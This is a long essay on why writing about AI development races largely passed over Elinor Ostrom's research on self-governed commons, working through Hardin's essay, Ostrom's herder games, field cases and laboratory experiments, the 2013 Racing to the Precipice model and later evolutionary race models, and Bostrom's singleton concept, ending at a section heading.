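# Why AI risk writing bypassed Elinor Ostrom's research on self-governed commons

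## Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's evidence that users can govern a commons

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. She gathered cases in which users had made their own rules, monitored one another and kept the resource productive, in some places for centuries. These cases were evidence against the view, held by many economists and ecologists of her time, that users would ruin such resources unless a government took charge or private owners divided them up. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work.

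Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a similar problem. Companies or countries racing to build powerful systems may each skimp on safety to avoid falling behind, although all of them would prefer that everyone took more care. Some of these writers have called the race a tragedy of the commons, and some have modelled it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have seldom cited Ostrom. Whether they missed something depends on what she found and for which resources. Her findings make most sense as a reply to Garrett Hardin's short 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons".

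### Hardin's herdsmen

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. For a long time, war, poaching and disease keep people and cattle few enough for the grass to hold out. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps everything he earns by selling it, which Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also eats shared grass, but the whole group bears that loss, so the owner's share is only a fraction of −1. If ten herdsmen split the loss equally, he comes out about 0.9 ahead. The others reason the same way, so they all keep adding animals, though none of them has to be malicious or stupid. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

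Hardin used cattle to illustrate an argument about human population, and he wanted to end the freedom to have as many children as one likes. He opened with the nuclear arms race and borrowed the idea of a problem with no technical solution from two writers on that subject, so his argument was easy to extend from pastures to rival powers.

Hardin proposed turning a resource into private property where people can fence it. For air and rivers, which nobody can fence, he wanted coercive laws, or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He rejected appeals to conscience because he thought people who heed them lose ground to people who don't, so that conscience dies out over the generations. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected.

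Hardin's examples of that formula were taxes, parking meters and the law against robbing banks, though a generous reading would also cover a village meeting that votes to fine its own members. By 1978, in a passage Ostrom later quoted against him, he was writing that a crowded world needs a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. Thirty years after the essay, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) admitted that his weightiest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He now accepted that rules can save a pasture, but he described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise and still left out the possibility that the users might write the rules.

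### Common-pool resources and open access

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) defined a common-pool resource as one that is hard to exclude users from and that shrinks for others with each unit taken. A fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the next, whereas any number of people can use a weather forecast without using it up. Her examples included groundwater basins, bridges, parking garages and shared mainframe computers, whose users compete for processing time. She also distinguished the stock, such as a fishing ground, from the flow of fish it yields, which can continue indefinitely if boats take no more, on average, than the ground replaces.

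None of this determines who may use the resource or on what terms. Under open access, anyone may use it and no rules limit use. Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource under open access. A village meadow with a list of members and a limit on cows is also a common-pool resource, but the villagers have closed it, so his reasoning does not apply to it without further argument. Restricting access is only a first step, since a small group of insiders can overgraze a meadow too, and Ostrom thought earlier scholars had put too much emphasis on boundaries alone.

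The distinction had practical consequences. The book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, describes governments that nationalised village forests on the assumption that villagers could not look after them. In some of these countries, the state hired too few foresters to enforce its rules and paid them so little that bribes became a regular part of their income. Villagers who had restrained their own cutting for generations lost the authority to do so. The policy had created open access where there had been none, and Ostrom cited studies of the damage in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

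### The herder games

The same chapter uses small games to quantify the dispute. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals for a season. Each can hold back and graze half that number, or overgraze by putting out as many animals as he thinks he can sell at a profit. The table shows one herder's profit, first with no regulation and then under two versions of a state that imposes a 2-unit fine for overgrazing.

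| What the herders do | No regulation | State that never errs | State that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| He holds back, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| He overgrazes, the other holds back | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

Without regulation, each herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, overgrazing earns him 11 units instead of 10, and if the other overgrazes, it earns him 0 instead of −1. Both therefore overgraze and end with nothing, though they could have had 10 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can improve his result by changing only his own choice. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners questioned separately.

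Ostrom accepted the arithmetic. She thought the prisoner's dilemma and similar models captured something real about collective-action problems, in which each party does better by not contributing even though all would do better if all contributed. She objected to policy advisers using the model as a metaphor. The prisoners cannot change the rules, because they are in jail and the prosecutor sets the rules, but herders who meet every day often can. An adviser who has already classed the herders as prisoners will not ask whether they have changed the rules.

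A perfectly informed state can solve the problem by fining herders who overgraze. If one herder holds back, the fine cuts the other's payoff for overgrazing from 11 to 9, less than the 10 he would get by holding back too. If one overgrazes, the other still does better by holding back, since he loses 1 instead of 2. Both therefore hold back and get 10 each. Ostrom pointed out that this result assumes the state knows how much grazing the meadow can bear, sees what every herder does, never punishes the wrong one and costs nothing to run.

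She then relaxed one of these assumptions, so that the state judges each herder correctly with probability *p*. Otherwise it fines him when he held back or lets him off when he overgrazed. If his neighbour holds back, a herder now earns 10 − 2(1 − *p*) by holding back too and 11 − 2*p* by overgrazing. Holding back earns more only when *p* is above 0.75, and the threshold is the same if the neighbour overgrazes. At 0.7, overgrazing earns 9.6 against 9.4, so both herders overgraze and each ends on −1.4, which is worse than having no state at all. The threshold depends on the size of the fine. A fine of 4 would lower it to 0.625, but each herder the state punished by mistake would lose more. A state that cannot tell who overgrazed may also not know the right fine, and Ostrom listed a badly set fine among the errors an ill-informed agency could make.

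In Ostrom's last game, the two herders write the contract themselves. Before the season, they negotiate how to share the meadow and pay for enforcement, and the contract binds them only if both agree. Either would veto an unequal split, so they divide the grazing and the enforcement cost equally. Each earns 10 minus his share of that cost, so the contract is worth making as long as the share is below 10. If talks fail, each earns zero, as before. The enforcer may be a court or a private arbitrator. She compared the arrangement to professional sports leagues, which hire people to enforce the leagues' own rules.

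The comparison is slightly unfair to the state, because Ostrom let the state make mistakes but gave the herders' contract an enforcer who makes none. She expected fewer mistakes under the contract because herders who use the same meadow every year know what it can carry, see what their neighbours do and have a motive to report cheating. She also said the arrangement was no panacea, since herders can misjudge the meadow and an enforcer can fail to keep a promise. The game shows that a third option is coherent, but it depends on an outside party able to hold both sides to their word, which rival states usually lack.

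### How real users did it

Fieldwork could show whether people actually behave like this, and a good deal of it already existed. Anthropologists, foresters, historians and irrigation specialists had spent years documenting local rules, mostly without reading one another's work. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University first identified nearly 1,000 relevant cases, and the bibliography later approached 5,000. They selected a much smaller set in which a researcher had done extended fieldwork and reported on the resource, the users, the rules and the results. They then coded these cases on a common form.

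The book compares three groups of cases. The first had lasted for generations: mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The second, which includes groundwater basins near Los Angeles, shows how users made new rules. The third contains failures and fragile cases, among them two Turkish fisheries, a Sri Lankan fishery, several Sri Lankan irrigation projects and the inshore fisheries of Nova Scotia. Ostrom picked cases that showed the process of self-governance clearly, much as a biologist picks a simple organism to study, and did not call them a random sample.

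Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, is among the best documented cases. The anthropologist Robert Netting had studied its records, which go back to 1224. Villagers owned their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately, but held the high summer pastures, forests, waste land, irrigation channels and paths in common. In 1483 they signed articles founding an association to regulate the pasture, forest and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter, which tied each family's use of the shared pasture to the hay it could grow on its own land.

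Enforcement took little extra work because herdsmen already had to count the cows on arrival to determine how much cheese each family would receive at the end of the summer. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half the money. For timber, a forester marked the trees that were ready, teams of households felled them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery assigned the piles. The land stayed productive for centuries. Netting argued that the villagers had chosen common ownership knowingly, since they had lived with both private and common property for at least 500 years and had matched each to the land it suited. Before the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration had also held down the population pressure that concerned Hardin.

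The inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, is a more recent case and shows users inventing the rules. In the early 1970s about 100 fishers were fighting, at times violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting with ways to share them. Under the resulting system, the fishers list the usable sites each September and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day, then switches to moving one site west after January, following the fish, so that everyone gets a turn at the good sites. Anyone who sneaks into a good spot will meet the fisher whose turn it is there. The fishers settled the few violations at the coffeehouse. No official could have drawn up that list of sites without fishing there for years, though national legislation gave the cooperative some standing to make local arrangements.

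Ostrom set firm limits on what such cases could establish. Each resource was renewable, scarce and within one country, and had between 50 and 15,000 users who depended on it for much of their income. The users could hurt one another badly but could not do major harm to outsiders, which ruled out one-sided pollution. She turned to global problems in later work. An AI race falls outside several of these limits because the developers may be in different countries and an accident could harm people who had no part in the race.

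### The eight design principles

Ostrom looked for specific rules shared by the lasting systems but found none. Törbel counted cows, Alicante auctioned water and its neighbours rationed it by turns. She set out the systems' more general similarities as eight design principles.

1. Clear boundaries. Users know who may take from the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Rules that fit the place. Limits on time, place, method and quantity suit local conditions and bear some relation to the labour or money each user puts in. In the Spanish irrigation systems, the farmers who received the most water paid the most in fees.
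3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
6. Conflict resolution. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home, including disputes over what a rule means. If every household owes a day's work on the canal, someone has to decide whether sending a child counts.
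7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' authority to make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises. In larger systems, small groups handle local matters inside bigger groups that handle shared ones. The Spanish irrigators had three or four such levels.

Monitoring and sanctions posed the harder theoretical problem. Punishing a cheat takes time and goodwill from the punisher, while the benefit goes to everyone, so a self-interested user should leave the job to somebody else. Yet in the long-lived cases users did it routinely, and outside authorities were too remote to do it for them. Part of Ostrom's explanation was that good rules make monitoring take almost no extra effort. A farmer waiting for his turn at the water is already there to see whether the previous farmer stops on time. Some guards also kept part of the fines. And a user who watches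 the others learns whether they are complying or taking advantage of his restraint.

The low first fines follow from the same reasoning. Most people in these systems kept the rules as long as most others did, and they needed reassurance more than threats. Some game-theoretic models of repeated dealings sustain cooperation by having everybody stop cooperating for good after one breach. Ostrom found nothing like that in the field. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka was stealing wood from the commons, and they all knew it. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, the thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. When drought struck another village, Shiwa, one breached dike could have ruined the neighbours, so all the adult men patrolled every night and watched each other. Tolerance depended on how much damage a single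 breach could do, which matters when applying the principles to a technology whose worst accidents might be irreversible.

In 1990, Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to call any item on it necessary. She had derived it from cases she already knew were successful, so others had to test it.

### Testing the principles

Two decades later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies published since the book that were relevant to the principles, whether or not the researchers had set out to test them. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Most of the criticism came from theoretical work. Nine abstract papers averaged 2.33, while detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and studies that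 synthesised several cases averaged 4.04.

Cox and colleagues then checked 77 individual cases to see whether each principle's presence went with success and its absence with failure. For every principle, the cases that fitted this pattern outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nested enterprises, which reached only the 10% level. They also split three of the principles in two, and found stronger evidence for a clear boundary around the group of users than for one around the resource.

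This is good support for a list that one researcher drew from a handful of villages and canals, but it has weaknesses. Most case reports lacked information on several principles, so the reviewers could not test all eight together or learn which ones still matter once the others are in place. They did not have two people code every case. The three reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught, and drew partly on the library of her research workshop there. Ostrom recommended the paper in a 2011 conference talk, according to a blog note titled *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*. None of this makes the findings wrong, but a review by outsiders would carry more weight. A more serious problem is that the review found only correlations. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to hold meetings and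 to look after a forest, in which case copying the meetings elsewhere would achieve less than we would expect from the figures. And every case concerned a community managing a shared resource, so the review could not show that the principles apply to companies or states in a race.

### How well known she was

Ostrom won half of the 2009 economics prize for showing that people can own natural resources in common and still manage them well, as Plus' *Leaving the markets* (2009) reported. The economist Oliver Williamson won the other half. Many economists had to look Ostrom up, and Steven Levitt, the University of Chicago economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, admitted he was one of them. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ostrom Does What Economists Should Do* (2009), he doubted that more than one in five academic economists could have said who she was or what she worked on. Even after reading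 her Wikipedia entry, he could not remember any economist mentioning her name. He thought this reflected badly on him, since she was among the most decorated political scientists alive.

Levitt was guessing without a poll, but other accounts support him. The textbook *Sustaining the Commons* names Paul Krugman, himself a Nobel laureate, among the economists who did not know her work. The New Republic's *The Nobel in Economics* reports that its writer had not come across either winner in two years of graduate economics. This suggests that Ostrom was not unusual in being little known, and Levitt also suspected that most young professors had barely heard of her co-winner, Williamson. Economists who worked on related questions did know her. Bruegel's *The fake Nobel*, a round-up of reactions, includes praise from Vernon Smith, an earlier laureate, for her mix of fieldwork, experiments and game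 theory, and Paul Romer's view that she was a better economist than colleagues who confuse assuming with understanding.

By Hardin's own account, his essay had spread beyond ecology into anthologies of law, philosophy, economics, psychology and half a dozen other subjects. Before Ostrom won the prize in October 2009, even a writer with a doctorate in economics could easily have picked up the phrase "tragedy of the commons" without coming across her name. After the prize, that was harder to excuse. In 2018, *Science*, which had published Hardin's essay, marked the essay's fiftieth anniversary with *Tragedy Revisited*. The article traced the essay's influence from climate change to the internet and singled out Ostrom for her challenge to it.

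## The 2013 game-theoretic model of an AI race

In October 2013, four years after Ostrom's prize, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published an eight-page mathematical model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI would gain an enormous advantage, and models how much safety rival teams would give up to get there first. The problem resembles Hardin's, because a team that drops a precaution keeps the whole benefit of moving faster, while everyone suffers if its AI goes wrong.

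Ostrom may be absent from this literature because writers on AI risk liked formal models, while she was known for studying villages and canals. Testing this explanation takes some algebra, because much depends on what the 2013 model's equations include and omit.

### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

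A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The number µ sets how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution adds only 1 point to its score, which is usually less than the gap between the two best teams. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

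### What the teams do when nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual situation in 2013, when researchers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice, so the solution is a safety level that each would keep if the others kept it too.

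At such a level every team wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the two are equal:

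*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

In the Nash equilibrium, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 0.5. Five teams each choose 0.2, so the risk is 0.8.

All the teams would do better with an agreement. In the two-team race, each team wins half the time and then succeeds half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. But if one team stays at full safety, the other can lower its safety level to about 0.82, win two races in three and raise its payoff to 0.54. This is a collective-action problem like the one facing Ostrom's two herders, except that the teams choose from a sliding scale of safety rather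 than between two actions. With five teams, an agreement on full safety would bring a proportionally larger gain, raising each team's payoff from 0.04 at equilibrium to 0.2.

### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

When every team knows every other team's capability, the race is between the leader and the runner-up, who trails by some gap Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's level, *s*. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can't set its safety any higher without being overtaken. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead can set its safety no higher than 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

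When µ = 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the risk of disaster is therefore about 0.67 with two teams and 0.83 with five, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 when teams have no information.

This is because a team that does not know its position might win without cutting corners, in which case lowering its safety would only make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is behind expects to lose unless it cuts corners, so it loses little by taking the risk. The leader must then cut its own precautions to stay in front.

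Armstrong and colleagues also worked out a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. In this case, weak teams take more risks with safety than strong ones. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
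| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Making capabilities public hardly changes the risk among five bitter rivals, because their race is already so dangerous, but it turns a perfectly safe race between two teams with moderate enmity into one with a 42% chance of disaster. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the most capable of five is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

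In the model, information means knowledge of how capable the teams are. Ostrom's irrigators and fishers monitored conduct, such as how much water a neighbour took. The equivalent in an AI race would be monitoring each team's precautions, but the model has no inspectors. In practice, an inspector who checked a laboratory's precautions would probably also learn something about how advanced its systems are. Armstrong and colleagues came close to this problem in a footnote, where they warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach.

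### Whom the authors cited

The 2013 report cites neither Hardin nor Ostrom. Of its seven references, six concern AI and the seventh is Bostrom's own classification of the ways true information can do harm. The report uses game theory throughout but cites no work of game theory.

*AI & Society* published a later version of *Racing to the precipice* online in 2015 and in print the following year (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016). Its abstract says the results point to ways of making AI development safer if they hold up in more realistic models, a condition missing from the earlier abstract. The reference list grew to twenty entries, adding Hardin's 1968 essay and work by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, among others, but it still did not include Ostrom.

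The authors did not explain these choices, but the addition of Hardin counts against the idea that they preferred formal sources, because his essay is far less mathematical than Ostrom's herder games. It also shows that the article's background reading included the commons by 2015, more than five years after Ostrom won her Nobel.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses a safety level once, without talking to the others. Nobody checks whether teams take the precautions they promised, nobody can punish those that don't, and the teams cannot vote to change how the race works. Starting with a simple model was reasonable, since the aim was to isolate the effects of skill, enmity and information. "Racing to the Precipice" lists possible refinements, including uncertain knowledge of capabilities, different enmities between different teams and a process that unfolds over time,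 but it does not list rules made by the teams themselves.

The text of *Racing to the Precipice* does discuss cooperation. It says people can work to reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. With that extra coordination, teams might also agree to move away from the Nash equilibrium when the race is especially dangerous. The brief passage ends with the line "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and doesn't explain how the teams would keep such an agreement. In the equations, trust can only appear as a lower value of enmity, *e*, which is fixed before the race begins.

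The model's equations are also in tension with its account of how real teams might arrive at the equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues described each team lowering its safety a little, then a little more, in response to cuts by the others. Teams can only respond to cuts they can see. If they can see them, and the race lasts for several rounds of cutting, they also have time to protest, threaten or offer a deal. The model rules out those responses because each team chooses only once.

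### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

The effect of such responses is partly an empirical question, and Ostrom had tested it more than twenty years earlier with her Indiana University colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1992) takes its title from Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. The three researchers tried agreements alone, punishments alone and the two together. The figures here come from two later summaries in which Ostrom described the design and results.

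Ostrom (2002) described the basic experiment in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens every round. They could put each token into an outside activity with a fixed return, like a job that pays a wage, or into a shared pool that represented a fishery or forest. The pool paid well at first but less as the group put in more. Its advantage over the outside activity peaked when the group invested 36 tokens in total and disappeared at 72. The Nash equilibrium was for each person to invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64, which earned the group 39% of the most it could have made from the pool. Participants kept their earnings, usually $15 to $25 for a session of up to an hour and a half.

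When participants could not communicate, they overused the pool about as badly as the theory predicted. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 34% of the maximum, and groups whose members had 25 each earned 21%. Although average results were close to the prediction, in many sessions nobody played the equilibrium strategy. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, described how people put more into the pool until returns collapsed, pulled back, and then put more in again once returns recovered.

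The experimenters then changed the rules. In some sessions, participants left their terminals and talked face to face, either once or before every round, then returned to make anonymous decisions. Nobody enforced their agreements. In other sessions, they could see how much each numbered participant had invested and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine any of them 10 to 80 cents. Under the assumptions of standard game theory, neither change should matter, because self-interested people would ignore unenforced promises and leave punishment to others.

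The table shows what groups with 25 tokens each earned, as a percentage of the maximum, according to the 2002 summary.

| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21 | 21 |
| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 |
| A discussion before every round | 73 | 73 |
| One discussion, with fines set by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| A discussion, with fines the group voted for | 93 | 90 |

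When participants could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than with no fines. They punished too much, and a few seem to have fined low investors whom they suspected of having fined them. Talk helped far more. With 10 tokens each and a discussion before every round, groups reached 99% of the maximum. With 25 tokens each, the temptation to cheat was greater, and participants broke their agreements in 13% of decisions even when they could talk every round. When they found that someone had cheated, they scolded the unknown offender at the next meeting, and this alone often worked.

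Talking did more than help people find the joint strategy that would earn the most. Ostrom cited an experiment in which Robert Moir simply told participants what that strategy was, and it made no difference except in the round straight after the announcement. People seemed to need a promise from the others and some evidence that the others were keeping it.

The best result in the table is the least certain. Ostrom reported in 1998 that the groups offered a vote were made up of people who had already taken part in the earlier experiments, and that only four of the six groups adopted fines. The two that declined averaged 56% of the maximum and broke their agreements 42% of the time. Groups willing to vote for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the vote may not explain the whole result. Some averages also differ between her two summaries. The earlier one gives −3% for the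 condition without talk or fines and 62% for repeated talk, though the conditions it covers come out in the same order.

In *Covenants*, adding fines to a single discussion raised the yield even after subtracting their cost. But *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in which fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the shared resource, with or without informal agreements. The agreements worked well without fines. The case for letting people talk is therefore stronger than the case for letting them punish one another.

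None of this shows that AI developers would keep their promises. The participants were playing for pocket money and could recover from a bad round. A race is also more vulnerable to a single cheat than a shared pool is. In a pool, one cheat among eight reduces the yield, but the other seven preserve most of it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions count, and the team that cheats is the one most likely to win. If each of eight people breaks an agreement 13% of the time, independently of the rest, at least one of them will do so in about two rounds out of three. Laboratory groups still achieved a 73% yield at that rate, but it could be ruinous in a race.

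Ostrom concluded that the standard theory predicted well when people could not communicate and no rules restrained them, a situation she compared to large, unorganised groups exploiting an international commons. An AI race between states or companies that refused to talk would fit this description. Her experiments cast doubt on extending the theory to races in which the participants can meet, as the leading AI developers of the 2010s certainly could.

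### Whether the mathematics kept her out

Ostrom's work seems formal enough for game theorists to use. The 1992 article cites John Nash, Reinhard Selten and John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize for their work on game theory. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources*, by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, has one chapter on the games that resource users play and another on how rules relate to games. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states*, Ostrom called her framework "consistent with game theory" but also reported that cheap talk had raised earnings, contrary to the theory's predictions.

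Ostrom had already modelled monitoring, the most obvious omission from the AI race model. In papers of 1991 and 1993, she and Franz Weissing treated irrigation as a game in which farmers may steal water and others may or may not catch them. In some of the game's equilibria, monitoring is useless or makes matters worse, while in others it limits theft, provided that whoever catches a thief earns enough to make watching worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues could have used this approach and kept their equations.

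The choice of a particular kind of game explains Ostrom's absence better than a taste for formality does. A one-shot game without communication or enforceable agreements leaves out the things she studied, so modellers who start with one have little reason to look her up. The 2013 modellers may have started there partly because they expected the first powerful AI to settle matters for good, leaving no later round in which to correct a mistake. A simpler reason may also be that they were drawing on a small literature about AI. Their short reference list includes nothing on arms races, fisheries or games, so Ostrom was one of many omissions.

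### Later race models with rounds, promises and penalties

If the one-shot game had been the obstacle, modellers should have mentioned Ostrom once they moved to repeated games with penalties. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several colleagues built such models from 2019 onwards. Their method, evolutionary game theory, simulates a population whose members tend to copy whoever is earning more.

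*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Safe teams pay a cost and move more slowly, while unsafe teams may lose everything in a disaster. Let *v* be the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one, and *p* its risk of disaster. In a short race for a large prize, the teams would all be better off safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is below 1. But safe behaviour spreads on its own only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is below 1, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival instead of sharing it. When *v* is 1.5, the two thresholds are risks of about 33% and 78%. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where corner-cutting spreads although it leaves the teams worse off.

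Han and colleagues included a chance of detection and a strategy of copying the other team's previous move, which Robert Axelrod had made famous in his work on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Neither kept teams safe in a short race, because a team caught cutting corners lost only that round's income, which was trivial next to the final prize. Detection worked much better in long races, where teams got most of their payoff from income along the way. This fits Ostrom's cases, in which users depended on the same water or fish year after year.

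Below the 33% threshold, the model treats unsafe development as the better outcome for everybody, but it counts only the developers. It measures welfare by their average payoff, and a variant that spreads the damage from a disaster more widely extends it only to the other teams in the race. Including the public would shrink the zone in which rules do more harm than good. This matters for the later papers, where over-regulation is a major concern.

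The next model added penalties and rewards. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier modelling of AI governance had not covered how incentives could make teams safer. In their model, safe teams could slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but lost some of their own speed by doing so. Punishment severe enough to halt an unsafe team made safety prevail throughout the dilemma zone, even if it halted the punisher too. Such punishment could also suppress risk-taking that was beneficial in the model.

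A year later Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, allowed pairs of teams to promise safety before they raced. A team that promised and cut corners faced a penalty from its partner or from an outside institution such as the European Union. A team that refused to promise could take risks without punishment, but teams willing to commit stopped being careful when racing against it. This raised safety in the dilemma zone without restricting low-risk innovation. When punishing greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, however, teams that promised and cheated reappeared. The scheme resembles the contract in Ostrom's last herder game and the fines that some of her laboratory groups chose for themselves.

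Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 one cites Ostrom or Hardin. The 2021 paper does cite two articles that Francisco Santos, one of Han's co-authors, helped to write, one on graduated punishment in the governance of risky public goods and the other on a bottom-up approach to governing "risky commons". He and his colleagues were working on subjects very close to Ostrom's, and their equations already included repeated rounds, promises and penalties, so neither formality nor the one-shot game can explain why they left her out. A more likely reason is that evolutionary game theorists had their own literature on punishment and commitment, and could cite one another for ideas that Ostrom had tested in the laboratory and observed in the field.

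## Bostrom's case for global control when one failure is fatal

The 2013 race model lasts one round. Nick Bostrom, one of its three authors and then the director of the Future of Humanity Institute, had a philosophical reason to take such a game seriously. He thought that some failures of coordination could destroy civilisation or fix its course for good, leaving no chance to try again. This would be a respectable reason to pass over Ostrom. The fishers of Alanya had more than a decade to work out a fair rota because the fishery survived their mistakes. That Bostrom passed over her for this reason is an inference, since neither of his two main papers on the subject mentions her.

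### A single agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify.

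Bostrom thought a singleton could solve problems that a world of many independent powers might never solve. His examples were arms races, a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, and a group that uses a technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else. He considered it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Human organisation had grown from bands to nation states and international bodies, and better surveillance could help it grow further and might also make a singleton permanent.

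A singleton's permanence also worried Bostrom. A badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or copy a neighbour's reforms, but a singleton has no neighbours, so if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it to reduce this danger.

One of his imagined examples has no ruler, only a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, joining benefits even people who don't care about it, so it could spread to everyone. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate a whole society, it would count as a singleton.

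This comes close to self-governance, because the members enforce the code themselves and the scheme works only if they can tell who is complying. But Bostrom did not explain how they would find out or who would bear the burden of doing so, questions Ostrom had studied in the field. His code is also universal, whereas each irrigation community she studied wrote rules for its own canals. Still, his definition allows for a worldwide agreement that AI developers write and enforce themselves, provided it binds all of them. He does not return to the idea in his later paper on dangerous technologies.

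The 2005 paper has five references and cites neither Hardin nor Ostrom. One of the five is the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a model of interstellar colonisation. The language of the commons was therefore already present in Bostrom's work, but it came from writing about space.

### Collaboration in *Superintelligence*

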